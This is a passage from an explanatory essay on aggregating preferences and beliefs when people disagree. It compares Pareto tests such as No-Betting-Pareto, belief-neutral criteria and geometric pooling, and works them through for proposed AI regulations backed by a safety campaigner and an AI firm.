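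If the minister adopts only the first, she has no guidance on what to believe. With equal weights this doesn't matter, because she can judge all three proposals without knowing how likely D is. But if she gave the firm's utility double weight, licences would be worth 5 − 12 = −7 in D and −6 + 10 = +4 in N. She should then accept them only if the probability of D is below 4/11, or about 0.36, and she would need a forecast from another source.

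### Ranges of probability

The impossibility theorems and the repair by Gilboa and colleagues assume that society has one exact probability for every event. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) relaxes this assumption. It allows individuals and society to have a range of plausible probabilities, and to prefer one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. If such a society follows every unanimous preference, its utility is still a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its range must lie inside the range of each person who has a positive weight.

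If the campaigner finds any probability from 0.3 to 0.8 plausible and the firm any from 0.01 to 0.4, society can take both into account by staying between 0.3 and 0.4. With these ranges, the two would no longer both want licences, because the campaigner would expect to lose 2.7 at a probability of 0.3. No overlapping ranges could make both want licences, because both would have to gain at a probability they share, and their gains from licences always add up to −1. If the campaigner's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the firm's is 0.01 to 0.1, both still want licences, but society has to ignore one of the ranges.

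For such cases Danan and colleagues offer a weaker principle, which applies only where people's tastes over the relevant outcomes coincide. Society can always satisfy it. Society's utility is still a weighted sum, and its probabilities can be any between those of its members. But society may be unable to decide. If the firm's utility counts double and society's probabilities range from the firm's 0.05 to the campaigner's 0.7, the expected gain from licences runs from +3.45 down to −3.7, so society cannot rank licences against the status quo. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, treats the belief-neutral criterion as a special case of this framework, and that criterion can also leave options unranked.

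Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, relaxed the demands on society further by dropping the requirement that a choice between two options ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. The impossibility remained unless everyone maximised expected utility with the same beliefs.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, went further and let plausibility come in degrees. Each person attaches a number to every probability, starting at zero for the most plausible, and tolerates an expected loss under that probability if it is no bigger than that number. Such a person may be unable to compare two options, and may rank a above b and b above c without ranking a above c. Nakamura allows society's preferences to take the same form, but society can give everyone a positive weight only if there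 is some probability that they all consider most plausible. If the campaigner considered 0.31 most plausible and the firm 0.30, society would have to ignore one of them, however plausible each found the other's figure.

The reason is that when only one person has a stake in a choice, the others are indifferent, so society must accept whatever that person accepts. After allowing for the weights, society must therefore be at least as tolerant of losses as each individual under every probability. But society has no tolerance under the probabilities it finds most plausible, so nobody with a positive weight can have any under those probabilities either. Nakamura leaves open whether some reasonable restriction of the Pareto principle would help. Danan and colleagues' restriction to shared tastes does not apply directly to his model, because tolerance for losses there cannot be measured separately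 from utility.

Even people who share the same range of probabilities can refuse to judge for different reasons. Kurata and Nakamura's two politicians did so, each relying on a different end of the range. If society must honour every shared refusal of this kind, in general it can take account of several people's values only if they all have the same single probability. If they share a range instead, one of them must be a dictator over values. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, find no such dictatorship when the probabilities are known and people are unsure only of their own tastes.

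Their remedy is to honour shared refusals only where tastes coincide. Suppose that both politicians would gain 30 from the reform in state A and lose 70 in state B, so it breaks even if the probability of A is 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and Bob 0.2 to 0.3. Neither will say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, because Bob's whole range is below 0.7 and Ann's extends below it. A society that adopted Ann's most optimistic figure, 0.8, would endorse the reform against the judgement of both. The remedy forbids this by requiring society to keep at least one probability between any figure Ann finds plausible and any figure Bob does. Any single figure from 0.3 to 0.6 meets this requirement. But if everyone's range is so wide that nobody can rank two options, society has to leave them unranked too, and a minister who must choose between them will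 need some other way to decide.

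## How can one test whether an agreement needs contradictory beliefs?

The impossibility theorems concern a society that must rank every option against every other. A minister considering one proposal has a smaller task. She can check whether its supporters could all still support it if they shared a single forecast. Economists have proposed several versions of this check, which give different results for pre-release approval.

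### One belief for everyone

The most permissive version is No-Betting-Pareto, which comes from Gilboa and colleagues. Let gᵢ(s) be party i's gain from a policy in state s, compared with the status quo. The policy passes if

1. Σₛ pᵢ(s) gᵢ(s) > 0 for every party i that the policy affects, where pᵢ is that party's own belief, and
2. there is one belief p₀ for which Σₛ p₀(s) gᵢ(s) > 0 for every such party.

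An agreement passes the test if everyone affected wants the policy and there is a single belief that would make them all want it if they shared it, even if nobody actually holds that belief. Gayer and colleagues compare the official to a mother whose two children want to trade. She may not be able to tell which child is mistaken, but she can find out whether one of them must be by asking whether a single consistent story could explain why both want the trade.

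Ann and Bill's oil bet needs contradictory beliefs, because Ann gains on average only if the probability of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill only if it is below. Agnes's deal with Barry doesn't, because he gains on average at any probability of success above 1/6 and she gains at any probability above zero.

To test the three AI proposals, suppose the campaigner and the firm assign the same probability p to AI becoming dangerous (state D). Under exclusive licences, the campaigner's expected gain is 5p − 6(1 − p) = 11p − 6, which is positive only if p is above 6/11, or about 0.55. The firm's is 5 − 11p, which is positive only if p is below 5/11, or about 0.45. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so both can expect to gain from licences only if their beliefs differ. Under pre-release approval, the two gains are 10p − 3 and 6 − 10p, which are both positive for any p between 0.3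 and 0.6. Under incident reporting, they are 7p + 1 and 3p + 2, which are positive for every p.

As in Mongin's argument, a policy that fails the test may still be a good one, but the agreement no longer counts in its favor. Gilboa and colleagues wanted the smallest defensible restriction on the Pareto principle, so a policy never passes their test if an affected party opposes it, and a policy that every affected party supports fails only when no belief could justify the agreement. The general idea behind the test is that a unanimous conclusion is less persuasive if anyone who accepts it must also accept that some of the people who reached it reasoned from a mistake.

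Checking the second condition also takes little information, since an official needs to know what each party stands to gain and lose, but not how likely each party thinks the states are. Gayer and colleagues show that a computer can check it quickly, even with many parties and states, by finding the belief that makes the smallest expected gain among the parties as large as possible. For approval that belief is p = 0.45, where both parties expect to gain 1.5. For licences it is p = 0.5, where both expect to lose 0.5.

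The official also doesn't have to compare one party's utility with another's, since doubling all the firm's figures would leave its cut-off at 5/11. But the ratio of gains to losses within each party does matter. If the firm stood to lose 4 instead of 6 in D under licences, its cut-off would rise to 5/9, or about 0.556, and the scheme would just pass. A firm that wanted the scheme could therefore understate its possible loss to help it pass.

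### Every average must gain somewhere

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when every weighted average of the parties' utilities rises in at least one state. Each average gives the campaigner's utility a weight λ between 0 and 1 and the firm's utility a weight of 1 − λ. One can think of the average as a measure of social welfare, or as the expected utility of someone who will be the campaigner with probability λ and the firm otherwise.

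Under exclusive licences, the average gain is 11λ − 6 in D and 5 − 11λ in the safe state, N. At λ = 0.5, it is −0.5 in both states, so no shared belief can justify the scheme. Under approval, the average gain is 11λ − 4 in D, which is positive if λ is above 4/11, and 6 − 9λ in N, which is positive if λ is below 2/3. Every λ meets at least one of these conditions, so approval passes the test. Under incident reporting, the average gain is positive in both states for every λ.

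If everyone expects to gain under a shared belief, so does any weighted average of the parties, and an average can expect to gain only if it gains in some state. The converse uses a game between two players. The first picks a state, the second picks a party, and the first receives that party's gain in that state. Either may choose at random, so the first player's probabilities amount to a belief and the second's to a weighted average of the parties. By the minimax theorem, the first player can guarantee a positive average payoff if and only if she could get one against every mixture of parties that she knew in advance. If every weighted average gains in some state, she could do that by picking that state. She therefore has a strategy that guarantees a positive average payoff against each party, and its probabilities are the shared belief.

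The test's name comes from a related result. Suppose people whose wealth is the same in every state redistribute money among themselves. If each cares only about their own wealth and none enjoys risk, they cannot all gain under any shared belief, because each person's expected wealth would have to rise while the total does not.

If a policy fails the test, an outsider can also infer from the parties' support for it that they disagree. Suppose a bookmaker knows the gains and losses from licences but not what anyone believes. Because both parties support the scheme, she can infer that the campaigner puts the probability of D above 6/11 and the firm puts it below 5/11. She can offer each of them a one-dollar bet at even odds, the campaigner on D and the firm on N. Each expects to win more than 9 cents, so both will accept even if she charges each a fee of 5 cents, and she makes 10 cents whatever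 happens. From their support for approval, she could infer only that the campaigner puts D above 0.3 and the firm puts it below 0.6. They might hold the same belief, so she could not be sure of finding takers for both sides. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, for deals in money, a bookmaker can construct such a bet exactly when no shared belief could justify the agreement.

### The pillow bet

No-Betting-Pareto never ranks the status quo above something that everybody wants. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a criterion that can. Its leading example is a $100 bet between Joe and Bob about the filling of a pillow. Joe gives natural down a probability of 0.9, while Bob gives it 0.1 and expects polyester. The only way to settle the bet is to cut the pillow open, and the winner must then spend $50 on a new one. Each man expects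 to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. But whatever the filling is, the $100 only moves from one man to the other, and together they end up $50 poorer.

The criterion starts from a set of reasonable beliefs, which normally contains every mixture of the parties' own. For the campaigner and the firm these are all the probabilities of D from 0.05 to 0.7. In the welfare form, the planner chooses a weight wᵢ for each party and compares the expected totals

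Σᵢ wᵢ Eₚ[uᵢ(x)] and Σᵢ wᵢ Eₚ[uᵢ(y)],

where Eₚ is the average under belief p. Option x is belief-neutral superior to y if its total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. With equal weights, not betting is superior to betting, because the bet costs $50 under every belief.

The criterion is often inconclusive. Suppose Bob is 90 percent sure that the pillow contains poison instead of polyester. Suppose also that getting rid of a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society and that it would not need to be replaced. The bet then has an expected total of −$35 by Joe's forecast and +$85 by Bob's. Brunnermeier and colleagues would have the planner leave the market alone in such a case. That is clear enough advice about a private bet, but not about a bill, because a government could follow it either by enacting what everyone wants or by doing nothing.

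The welfare form also depends on the weights. Joe expects to gain $35 from the original bet and expects Bob to lose $85. If Joe's dollars counted for more than about 2.4 times Bob's, the bet would raise the total under Joe's forecast and lower it under Bob's, so neither option would be superior.

The efficiency form of the test does not require the planner to choose weights. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some available alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from one belief to another. An option is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any reasonable belief. Joe and Bob's bet is belief-neutral inefficient. Under Joe's forecast, both would do better if Bob paid Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone, because Joe would gain $80 instead of $35 and Bob would lose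 $80 instead of $85. Under Bob's forecast, the payment would go from Joe to Bob.

Licences resemble the pillow bet because the parties' gains add up to −1 in both states. By the firm's forecast, the campaigner loses 5.45 and the firm gains 4.45, so both would do better if the campaigner paid the firm 5 and the government dropped the scheme. But this assumes that they can exchange utility like money, which may not hold here because the campaigner's loss is a worry about who will own a powerful technology. A simpler objection is that both parties do better under approval than under licences in both states. If the minister can choose approval instead, licences are inefficient even if the parties can't pay each other.

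Suppose she can adopt at most one of the three proposals and cannot arrange payments. Reporting is then efficient, because the campaigner prefers it to the alternatives at every probability of D. Approval falls into neither class. If the probability of D is above 4/13 (about 0.31), reporting is better than approval for both parties, but below that the firm prefers approval.

Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted, though not whose. Joe and Bob might simply enjoy betting enough to accept the destroyed pillow, and a planner can ask them whether they do. For financial markets she has other evidence, such as the losses people tend to make when they invest heavily in their own employers. She has no comparable record for dangerous AI. The campaigner and the firm may each have reasoned well from different starting assumptions, a possibility the paper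 mentions but sets aside. A planner needs more evidence of error to condemn what both of them want than to decline to count their agreement.

### Judging by the other party's forecast

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test than No-Betting-Pareto. They imagine that Ann asks her father about a trade with Bill. If Ann trusts her own forecast, her father points out, she must think that Bill is making a mistake, and that she is taking advantage of it. In good faith she should have warned him off. A deal meets their standard, Unanimity Pareto, if

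Σₛ pₖ(s) gᵢ(s) > 0 for every party i and every party k.

This test requires that everyone gain under each party's actual belief, which means everyone also gains under any mixture of those beliefs. With two parties, there are four calculations to check. Unlike No-Betting-Pareto, however, the test requires the official to know what people believe. If she has to ask them, they may distort their answers. The campaigner and the firm could win approval by claiming to believe that the probability of D is 0.55 and 0.35, respectively.

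The two tests give different results for a deal between Ada and Babbage. Ada will work sixteen hours a day for three years on a new company in return for half the profits, and she puts its chance of success at 0.9. Babbage puts it at 0.3, which is enough for him to invest $1 million. The deal passes No-Betting-Pareto because both would want it if they shared Ada's forecast. But it fails the stricter test because Babbage thinks a 0.3 chance of success doesn't justify Ada's spending three years away from her children.

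Approval fails this test more thoroughly. Ada's forecast would justify the company for both partners, but the campaigner and the firm would each expect to lose from approval if they adopted the other's forecast. That is also why approval failed Billot and Qu's condition. The two would stop agreeing about the policy if either fully persuaded the other, but both would still want it if they met halfway, at around 0.4 or 0.5. Approval therefore doesn't need contradictory beliefs, since two people with the same moderate forecast could support it for these reasons. But the campaigner and the firm each support it while thinking the other is making a mistake.

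In *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, Qu (2017) proposes a test of intermediate strictness. It adds to No-Betting-Pareto the condition that the shared belief must keep any probability on which the parties already agree. His example is another pillow, which may contain feathers, polyester or goose down. Alice and Bob both give goose down a probability of 0.1. Alice gives polyester 0.8 and feathers 0.1, while Bob gives polyester 0.1 and feathers 0.8. If they find goose down, they will resell the pillow and make $30 each. If they find polyester, Alice wins $10 and Bob loses $100, which includes the price of the ruined pillow. If they find feathers, these payoffs are swapped. Alice expects 0.1 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = $1, and so does Bob.

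The bet passes No-Betting-Pareto, because Alice and Bob would both gain if they gave goose down a probability of 0.7, feathers 0.2 and polyester 0.1. Qu objects that they both give goose down a probability of only 0.1. If that probability is held fixed, Alice gains only if feathers have a probability below about 0.11, and Bob gains only if polyester does. The two probabilities must add up to 0.9, so they can't both be that low, and the bet fails Qu's condition. The condition changes nothing in the three AI cases, because the only probability the campaigner and the firm agree on is the trivial one that either D or N will happen.

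| Test | Exclusive licences | Pre-release approval | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Betting-Pareto | Fails: the campaigner needs p above 6/11, the firm below 5/11 | Passes for p between 0.3 and 0.6 | Passes for every p |
| Belief-consistent test | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Gain by each party's own belief | Fails: each party would lose by the other's forecast | Fails: each party would lose by the other's forecast | Passes |
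| Belief-neutral, welfare form, equal weights | Worse than the status quo: total −1 under every belief | Better: total +3 under every belief | Better: total between +3.5 and +10 |
| Belief-neutral, efficiency form, at most one policy and no payments | Inefficient | Neither | Efficient |

Only the welfare row depends on the parties' weights. Suppose the firm's utility counts k times as much as the campaigner's. Licences are worse than the status quo under every reasonable belief only if k is between about 0.63 and 1.22. Outside that range the criterion doesn't rank the two, and no value of k makes licences better. Approval is better than the status quo if k is between about 0.45 and 4, and is otherwise unranked. Reporting is better at any positive k. The minister can therefore recommend approval with only a rough idea of how to weigh the two parties' utilities, but needs a fairly exact weighting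 to condemn licences on welfare grounds.

### Approving a bet in stages

If a first reform passes a test, and a second reform passes when compared with the first, one would expect the two together to pass when compared with the original situation. Gayer and colleagues show that this holds for their own test but not for No-Betting-Pareto, because each comparison may use a different shared belief and there may be no single belief that justifies the whole change.

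Exclusive licences can pass the test in this way. Suppose that the government first introduces licences with inspections and lets newcomers apply. This stage is worth +1 in D and 0 in N to the campaigner, and −5 in D and +1 in N to the firm, which has now sunk its capital. Both want it, and both would still want it if they shared a probability of 0.1 for D. Later the government closes the list to newcomers, which is worth a further +4 in D and −6 in N to the campaigner, and −1 in D and +4 in N to the firm. Both want this stage too, and both would still want it if they shared a probability of 0.7 for D. Together the two stages make up the original scheme, which is worth +5 in D and −6 in N to the campaigner, and −6 in D and +5 in N to the firm. No shared probability for D would make both want that scheme.

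Gayer and colleagues prove that nobody can build up a pure money bet from such steps, as long as each step only redistributes a fixed amount of wealth. Legislation is not limited to redistributing a fixed amount of wealth, so their proof does not cover it. The minister can avoid the problem by testing the whole programme against the situation before it began, provided she knows at the first stage what the later stages will be.

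### Could everyone be wrong?

The tests also differ over which shared beliefs to consider. Gilboa and colleagues allow any belief at all, whereas Brunnermeier and colleagues normally consider only mixtures of the parties' own. The choice matters for Amy and Bruce, who are considering a change with these effects:

| State | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | Amy's gain | Bruce's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
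| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.375 | −1 | 0 |

Amy gains on average if state 1 is likelier than state 3, and Bruce gains if state 2 is likelier than state 1. Each believes their own condition holds. For both to gain under a single shared belief, state 2 must be the likeliest, followed by state 1 and then state 3. Probabilities of 0.325 for state 1, 0.375 for state 2 and 0.3 for state 3 meet this requirement, so the change passes No-Betting-Pareto. But Amy thinks states 2 and 3 are equally likely and Bruce thinks state 3 is likelier, so no mixture of their beliefs makes state 2 likelier than state 3. With equal weights, the change adds 1 to the total in state 2 and subtracts 1 in state 3. The expected change in the total is zero by Amy's belief and −0.05 by Bruce's, so the belief-neutral criterion ranks the status quo above the change, even though the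 change passes No-Betting-Pareto.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and it is hard to rule out that both are. If we treat each person's belief as an estimate with a margin of error, the truth may well lie outside the range of the estimates. The belief that would justify Amy and Bruce's change gives every state a probability within 0.075 of the one each of them gives it.

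Disagreement among experts can be a reason to distrust all of them, even when they recommend the same action. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a risky option worth 1 in either of two good states and −2 in a bad one. The risky option has the higher expected value if the probability of the bad state is below 1/3. Suppose one expert is almost certain of the first good state and another is almost certain of the second. Both recommend the risky option, and it has the higher expected value under every mixture of their beliefs. A decision-maker might still conclude from their disagreement that neither expert knows much, assign the bad state a probability above 1/3 and choose the safe option.

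Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that their criterion targets the harm people do by disagreeing, and that the range of beliefs from the most optimistic party to the most pessimistic is usually wide enough for that purpose. They accept that the criterion can miss errors everyone shares. A planner with independent knowledge may widen the range, or exclude a belief that someone holds but she knows is wrong. These adjustments are sensible, but they make the verdict depend on her own forecasts, which the criterion was meant to avoid.

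Doubting the parties' range of beliefs, and so considering a wider set, makes an agreement easier to justify under No-Betting-Pareto, where only one belief in the set has to support it, but makes a verdict harder to reach under the belief-neutral criterion, where every belief has to support the same one. The decision-maker who distrusts both experts has become more cautious about what they recommend. Her doubts would not make No-Betting-Pareto stricter, since the risky option would still pass that test on the experts' own forecasts.

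The dispute cannot affect the three AI cases as they stand, because they have only two states. The campaigner gains from approval if the probability is above one cut-off, and the firm gains if it is below another. The campaigner's probability of 0.7 is above the first cut-off, and the firm's 0.05 is below the second. So if both would gain at some probability, they must also both gain at some probability between 0.05 and 0.7. The only beliefs under which both gain can lie outside the parties' range only when there are at least three states, as in Amy and Bruce's case.

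Qu defends his compromise by arguing that officials usually justify intervention by pointing to conflicting beliefs, and that this reason doesn't apply where beliefs agree. Brunnermeier and colleagues impose a similar restriction in an example about seat belts. Every driver knows the average accident rate but expects the accidents to happen to other people, so no driver sees a personal reason to wear a belt. A planner who keeps the agreed average fixed can still conclude that a seat-belt law would help drivers as a group.

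But Pivato and Tchouante objected to the restricted Pareto condition because people with different private information can agree on a probability by accident. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses a horse race to illustrate the same problem. Suppose Alice has learned that the first of three horses cannot win, and Bob has learned that the second cannot. If each thinks the remaining two are equally likely to win, both give the third horse a probability of one half. Qu's test would hold that figure fixed, although their combined information shows that the third horse will win.

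### Remote states and missing ones

No-Betting-Pareto is open to an odd kind of manipulation because it allows any belief to be chosen. Gilboa and colleagues describe Abigail and Bart, who can each invest two units of income in a joint project. The project returns three units to Abigail and nothing to Bart in state 1, nothing to Abigail and three to Bart in state 2, and four to each in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. In either of those states the project loses money overall, and the investment is a bet. The investment still passes No-Betting-Pareto, because both would invest if they thought all three states were equally likely.

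Gilboa and colleagues defend this verdict by arguing that an observer who sees two people stake everything on incompatible certainties has reason to doubt whatever else they are sure of, including that state 3 is impossible. However, they admit that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. Any agreement that fails the test could pass if one added a state in which the policy brings everyone eternal bliss, because a hypothetical shared belief can give that state a high probability even if everybody actually gives it a probability of zero.

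The trick works on exclusive licences. Suppose we add a state that both parties consider impossible, in which the licensed companies quickly cure most diseases, and that this is worth +100 to each party. If the shared belief assigns this state a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally between D and N, each party's expected gain is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5. The scheme now passes, although neither party has changed its mind. In terms of the theorem, every weighted average now shows a gain in the added state.

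The belief-neutral criterion and the test by Gayer and colleagues avoid this problem, because any mixture of two zero probabilities is zero. Qu's condition also blocks the example, since the parties agree that the miracle is impossible, but a slight disagreement would remove that protection. If the campaigner gave the miracle a probability of one in a thousand and the firm gave it two in a thousand, they would no longer agree exactly on its probability, and the shared belief could again set it at 0.01. An official who uses either of these tests would have to consider whether any sensible person could hold the belief that made the policy pass.

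All these tests assume that the parties agree on what the possible states are. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a tension in taking the list of states as settled while treating beliefs as uncertain or even unobservable. They expect an analyst to find agreement on the states more easily than on the probabilities. That is plausible for an oil price, which will either exceed $100 or not. It is less plausible for "AI becomes dangerous within a decade", which covers many different situations, and a policy may work well in some and badly in others.

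The tests can miss a bet if the list of possibilities is too short. Incident reporting passed every test because both parties gain in D and in N. But suppose the bill does not specify whether the public body will name the company behind each incident. The campaigner is certain that it will. Anonymous reports would be worth −10 to the campaigner, who expects that they would make the scheme ineffective and give the government an excuse to do nothing more. The firm is certain that the reports will be anonymous. Being named would be worth −10 to the firm, because it would lose customers and face lawsuits. Each party's gains are the same as before if its expectation about names is right.

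Let q be the probability, shared by both parties, that the reports will name companies. The campaigner gains at most 8 if they do and loses 10 if they don't, so it can expect to gain only if q is above 5/9. The firm gains at most 5 if the reports are anonymous and loses 10 if they aren't, so it can expect to gain only if q is below 1/3. No value of q meets both conditions. The two parties would still have sent the minister the same letters of support and the same estimates for D and N, because each had included its own guess about the public body in its figures.

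## Is agreement among people who disagree evidence that they are right?

When people with opposite biases agree, their agreement is good evidence that they are right about some questions of fact, but often not about policies. A minister who knows that the campaigner and the firm disagree about AI may still be impressed that they want the same policy, because it seems unlikely that opposite biases would lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

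Suppose the minister asks both parties whether an AI model can break into a hospital's network. The campaigner is quick to raise the alarm, and would say yes 90 percent of the time if the model could do it and 60 percent of the time if it couldn't. The firm, which sells the model and hates to admit a problem, would say yes 40 percent of the time if the model could do it and 5 percent of the time if it couldn't. Both say yes. The campaigner's answer multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the firm's multiplies them by 0.4/0.05 = 8. If their errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by 12, so a minister who began at 50 percent should now be about 92 percent sure. The firm's answer is stronger evidence than the campaigner's because the firm spoke against its own interest.

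Support for exclusive licences is different, because each party is answering a different question. The campaigner's support shows it thinks dangerous AI (state D) more likely than not, and the firm's shows it thinks the opposite. If the minister thinks each judges such matters correctly 70 percent of the time, the campaigner's support multiplies her odds of D by 7/3 and the firm's multiplies them by 3/7, so her odds don't change. Their agreement also can't be evidence that both will gain, since one loses in D and the other loses in the safe state, N.

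Both parties would support incident reporting whatever they thought about D, so their support gives her no evidence about how dangerous AI is. The case for reporting depends on its gains in both states, and would be just as strong if the parties had never disagreed.

### Condorcet's condition

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when adding people makes a verdict more credible. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of jurors voting on a question with one correct answer. It assumes that each juror is more likely than not to be right and that their errors are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, whether one juror is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time,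 the majority of a three-person jury is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98 percent.

Shared sources can remove this advantage. Suppose each of the 101 jurors tosses a coin to decide whether to follow a published report or think independently, and the report is also right 60 percent of the time. Each juror then has an 80 percent chance of being right when the report is right, but only a 30 percent chance when it is wrong. The majority will therefore almost always agree with the report, so the jury is no more accurate than the report alone, and adding another thousand jurors wouldn't change that.

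The theorem also requires the correct answer to be the same for everyone. "Will I gain from licences?" has opposite correct answers for the campaigner and the firm. "Will AI become dangerous within a decade?" has the same correct answer for both, but they disagree about it.

### Two balls from an urn

People who want the same thing can also agree about a fact when an observer has good reason to conclude the opposite. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 percent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer sees neither ball, but all three know the proportions. She asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two.

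Someone who has drawn a white ball answers 0.1, because the number of white balls is even only if the other person drew white too. Someone who has drawn black answers 0.9. If both answer 0.1, the observer can infer that both drew white, so she knows for certain that the number is two, which is even.

| Balls drawn | The two answers | Average answer | Probability of an even total, given both answers |
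|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One of each | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both white | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The observer can always work out the truth from the two answers, although neither person knows it. She would lose this information if she averaged the answers, as linear pooling does.

Mongin suggested repairing the Pareto principle by no longer applying it to spurious agreements, but he uses the example against his own suggestion. Suppose both people have drawn white, and someone offers them a bet in which each wins a dollar if the total is odd and loses a dollar if it is even. Each expects to gain 80 cents. They have the same forecast and the same interests, so their agreement is not spurious. The bet also passes No-Betting-Pareto, the stricter test of Gayer and colleagues, and the belief-neutral criterion, yet both people will lose a dollar.

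In the urn example, a minister also has a reason to study people's preferences, even if she gives their unanimity no authority. She could work out the two people's probabilities from the bets they would accept, and then use those probabilities to work out the colours of the balls. Some economists of the ex post school see it as an advantage that their approach needs less information about people's preferences before the event. Mongin replies that an observer who ignored those preferences would throw away useful evidence.

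### Complementary ignorance

Mongin and Pivato describe a related problem, complementary ignorance, in which people agree only because each lacks information that the other has. For example, someone draws a card from a pack with a single joker. The card has a 0.49 probability of being red, 0.49 of being black and 0.02 of being the joker. Alice learns in private that the card is not black, and Bob learns that it is not red. Each now gives the joker a probability of about 0.04, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card. But their combined information rules out both red and black, so the card must be the joker.

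Averaging Alice's and Bob's probabilities for the joker still gives 0.04. The restricted Pareto condition that Gilboa and colleagues proposed also gives the wrong answer. It applies because Alice and Bob agree on the joker's probability, and it requires society to bet on an ordinary card.

A defender of averaging could say that the observer should average Alice's and Bob's original beliefs and then add the news that the card is the joker. Mongin and Pivato point out that the observer must have worked out this news from Alice's and Bob's current beliefs, so the averaging contributes nothing. A defender could also limit averaging to beliefs that don't rest on private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the probabilities that matter in economic policy usually reflect something people have already learned. Their own solution doesn't connect society's beliefs to individuals' beliefs. They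 acknowledge that this avoids a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

Geometric pooling gets the joker right. It multiplies people's probabilities for each state, after raising each to a power that serves as that person's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

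P(s) = p₁(s)^a₁ × p₂(s)^a₂ × … × pₙ(s)^aₙ / C,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to one and C does the rescaling. Bob gives red a probability of zero and Alice gives black a probability of zero, so both products are zero. Only the joker is left, and its pooled probability is 1.

How well geometric pooling works depends on how much detail the observer asks for. If she asks only whether the card is the joker, Alice and Bob both answer 0.04, and pooling gives 0.04. In the urn example, two answers of 0.1 pool to 0.1. But if she asks each person for the probability of every possible pair of draws, the true pair is the only one that neither has ruled out, so pooling gives it a probability of 1.

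The drawback is that one person can veto a state by giving it a probability of zero. If the campaigner were certain of D and the firm were certain of N, both products would be zero and the rule would produce no result.

With their actual beliefs and equal weights, the product for D is √(0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.187, and the product for N is √(0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.534. Rescaling gives D a probability of about 0.26, whereas averaging gives 0.375. The firm has more influence under geometric pooling because odds of 19 to 1 against D are a stronger opinion than odds of 7 to 3 in favour. The difference can change a decision. If the minister counts the firm's utility double, licences are worth −7 in D and +4 in N, so their expected value is about −0.1 under averaging and +1.1 under geometric pooling.

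A common argument for geometric pooling is that new evidence has the same effect whether people take it into account before or after pooling. Suppose researchers make a discovery twice as likely in D as in N. The campaigner's probability rises to 0.82 and the firm's to 0.10, and these pool to 0.41. Updating the earlier pool of 0.26 also gives 0.41. With averaging, the result is 0.46 if the parties update first and 0.55 if the minister averages first.

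*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* questions whether the order of averaging and updating should always be irrelevant. The campaigner thought the discovery more likely than the firm did, so the discovery is also some evidence that the campaigner is the better forecaster. Averaging first takes this into account. In the paper's example, Alice gives 0.9 to no outbreak of a disease and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild. Someone who trusted them equally and knew only their current opinions would give a mild outbreak a probability of one half. Averaging their original beliefs and then updating gives it only about 0.09, because Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely. The paper shows that the order makes no difference when everyone had given the news the same probability beforehand.

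For a question with only two states, both rules always give an answer between the highest and lowest estimates, but the evidence may support a figure outside that range. Suppose the campaigner and the firm had both started by giving D a probability of 0.01, and each had then found independent evidence that raised it, to 0.7 for the campaigner and 0.05 for the firm. Together, the two pieces of evidence would justify about 0.92. If both had started at 0.5, the same final estimates would justify only about 0.11. The minister cannot tell from the estimates alone which figure is closer to the truth.

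### What exchanging estimates can do

In the urn example, the two people can correct their mistake if they hear each other's answers. Each realises that the other must have drawn white, and both change their answer from 0.1 to 1. The observer can safely accept this second unanimous judgement. More complicated cases might take more rounds of sharing answers. Mongin conjectures that, for any fixed number of rounds, there is an example in which the unanimous answer is still misleading.

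This question is closely related to a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start with the same probabilities and update them rationally on what they learn, they cannot have different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. Probabilities are common knowledge when each person knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

People can reach the same figure without having shared all their information. If half the balls in the urn were white, each person would answer 0.5 whatever colour they had drawn. They would learn nothing from exchanging these answers, although showing each other the balls would settle the question.

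If the campaigner and the firm met Aumann's conditions and their estimates became common knowledge, they would have to agree on the probability of D. At least one of them would then stop supporting licences, but both could still support pre-release approval if they settled on a moderate figure.

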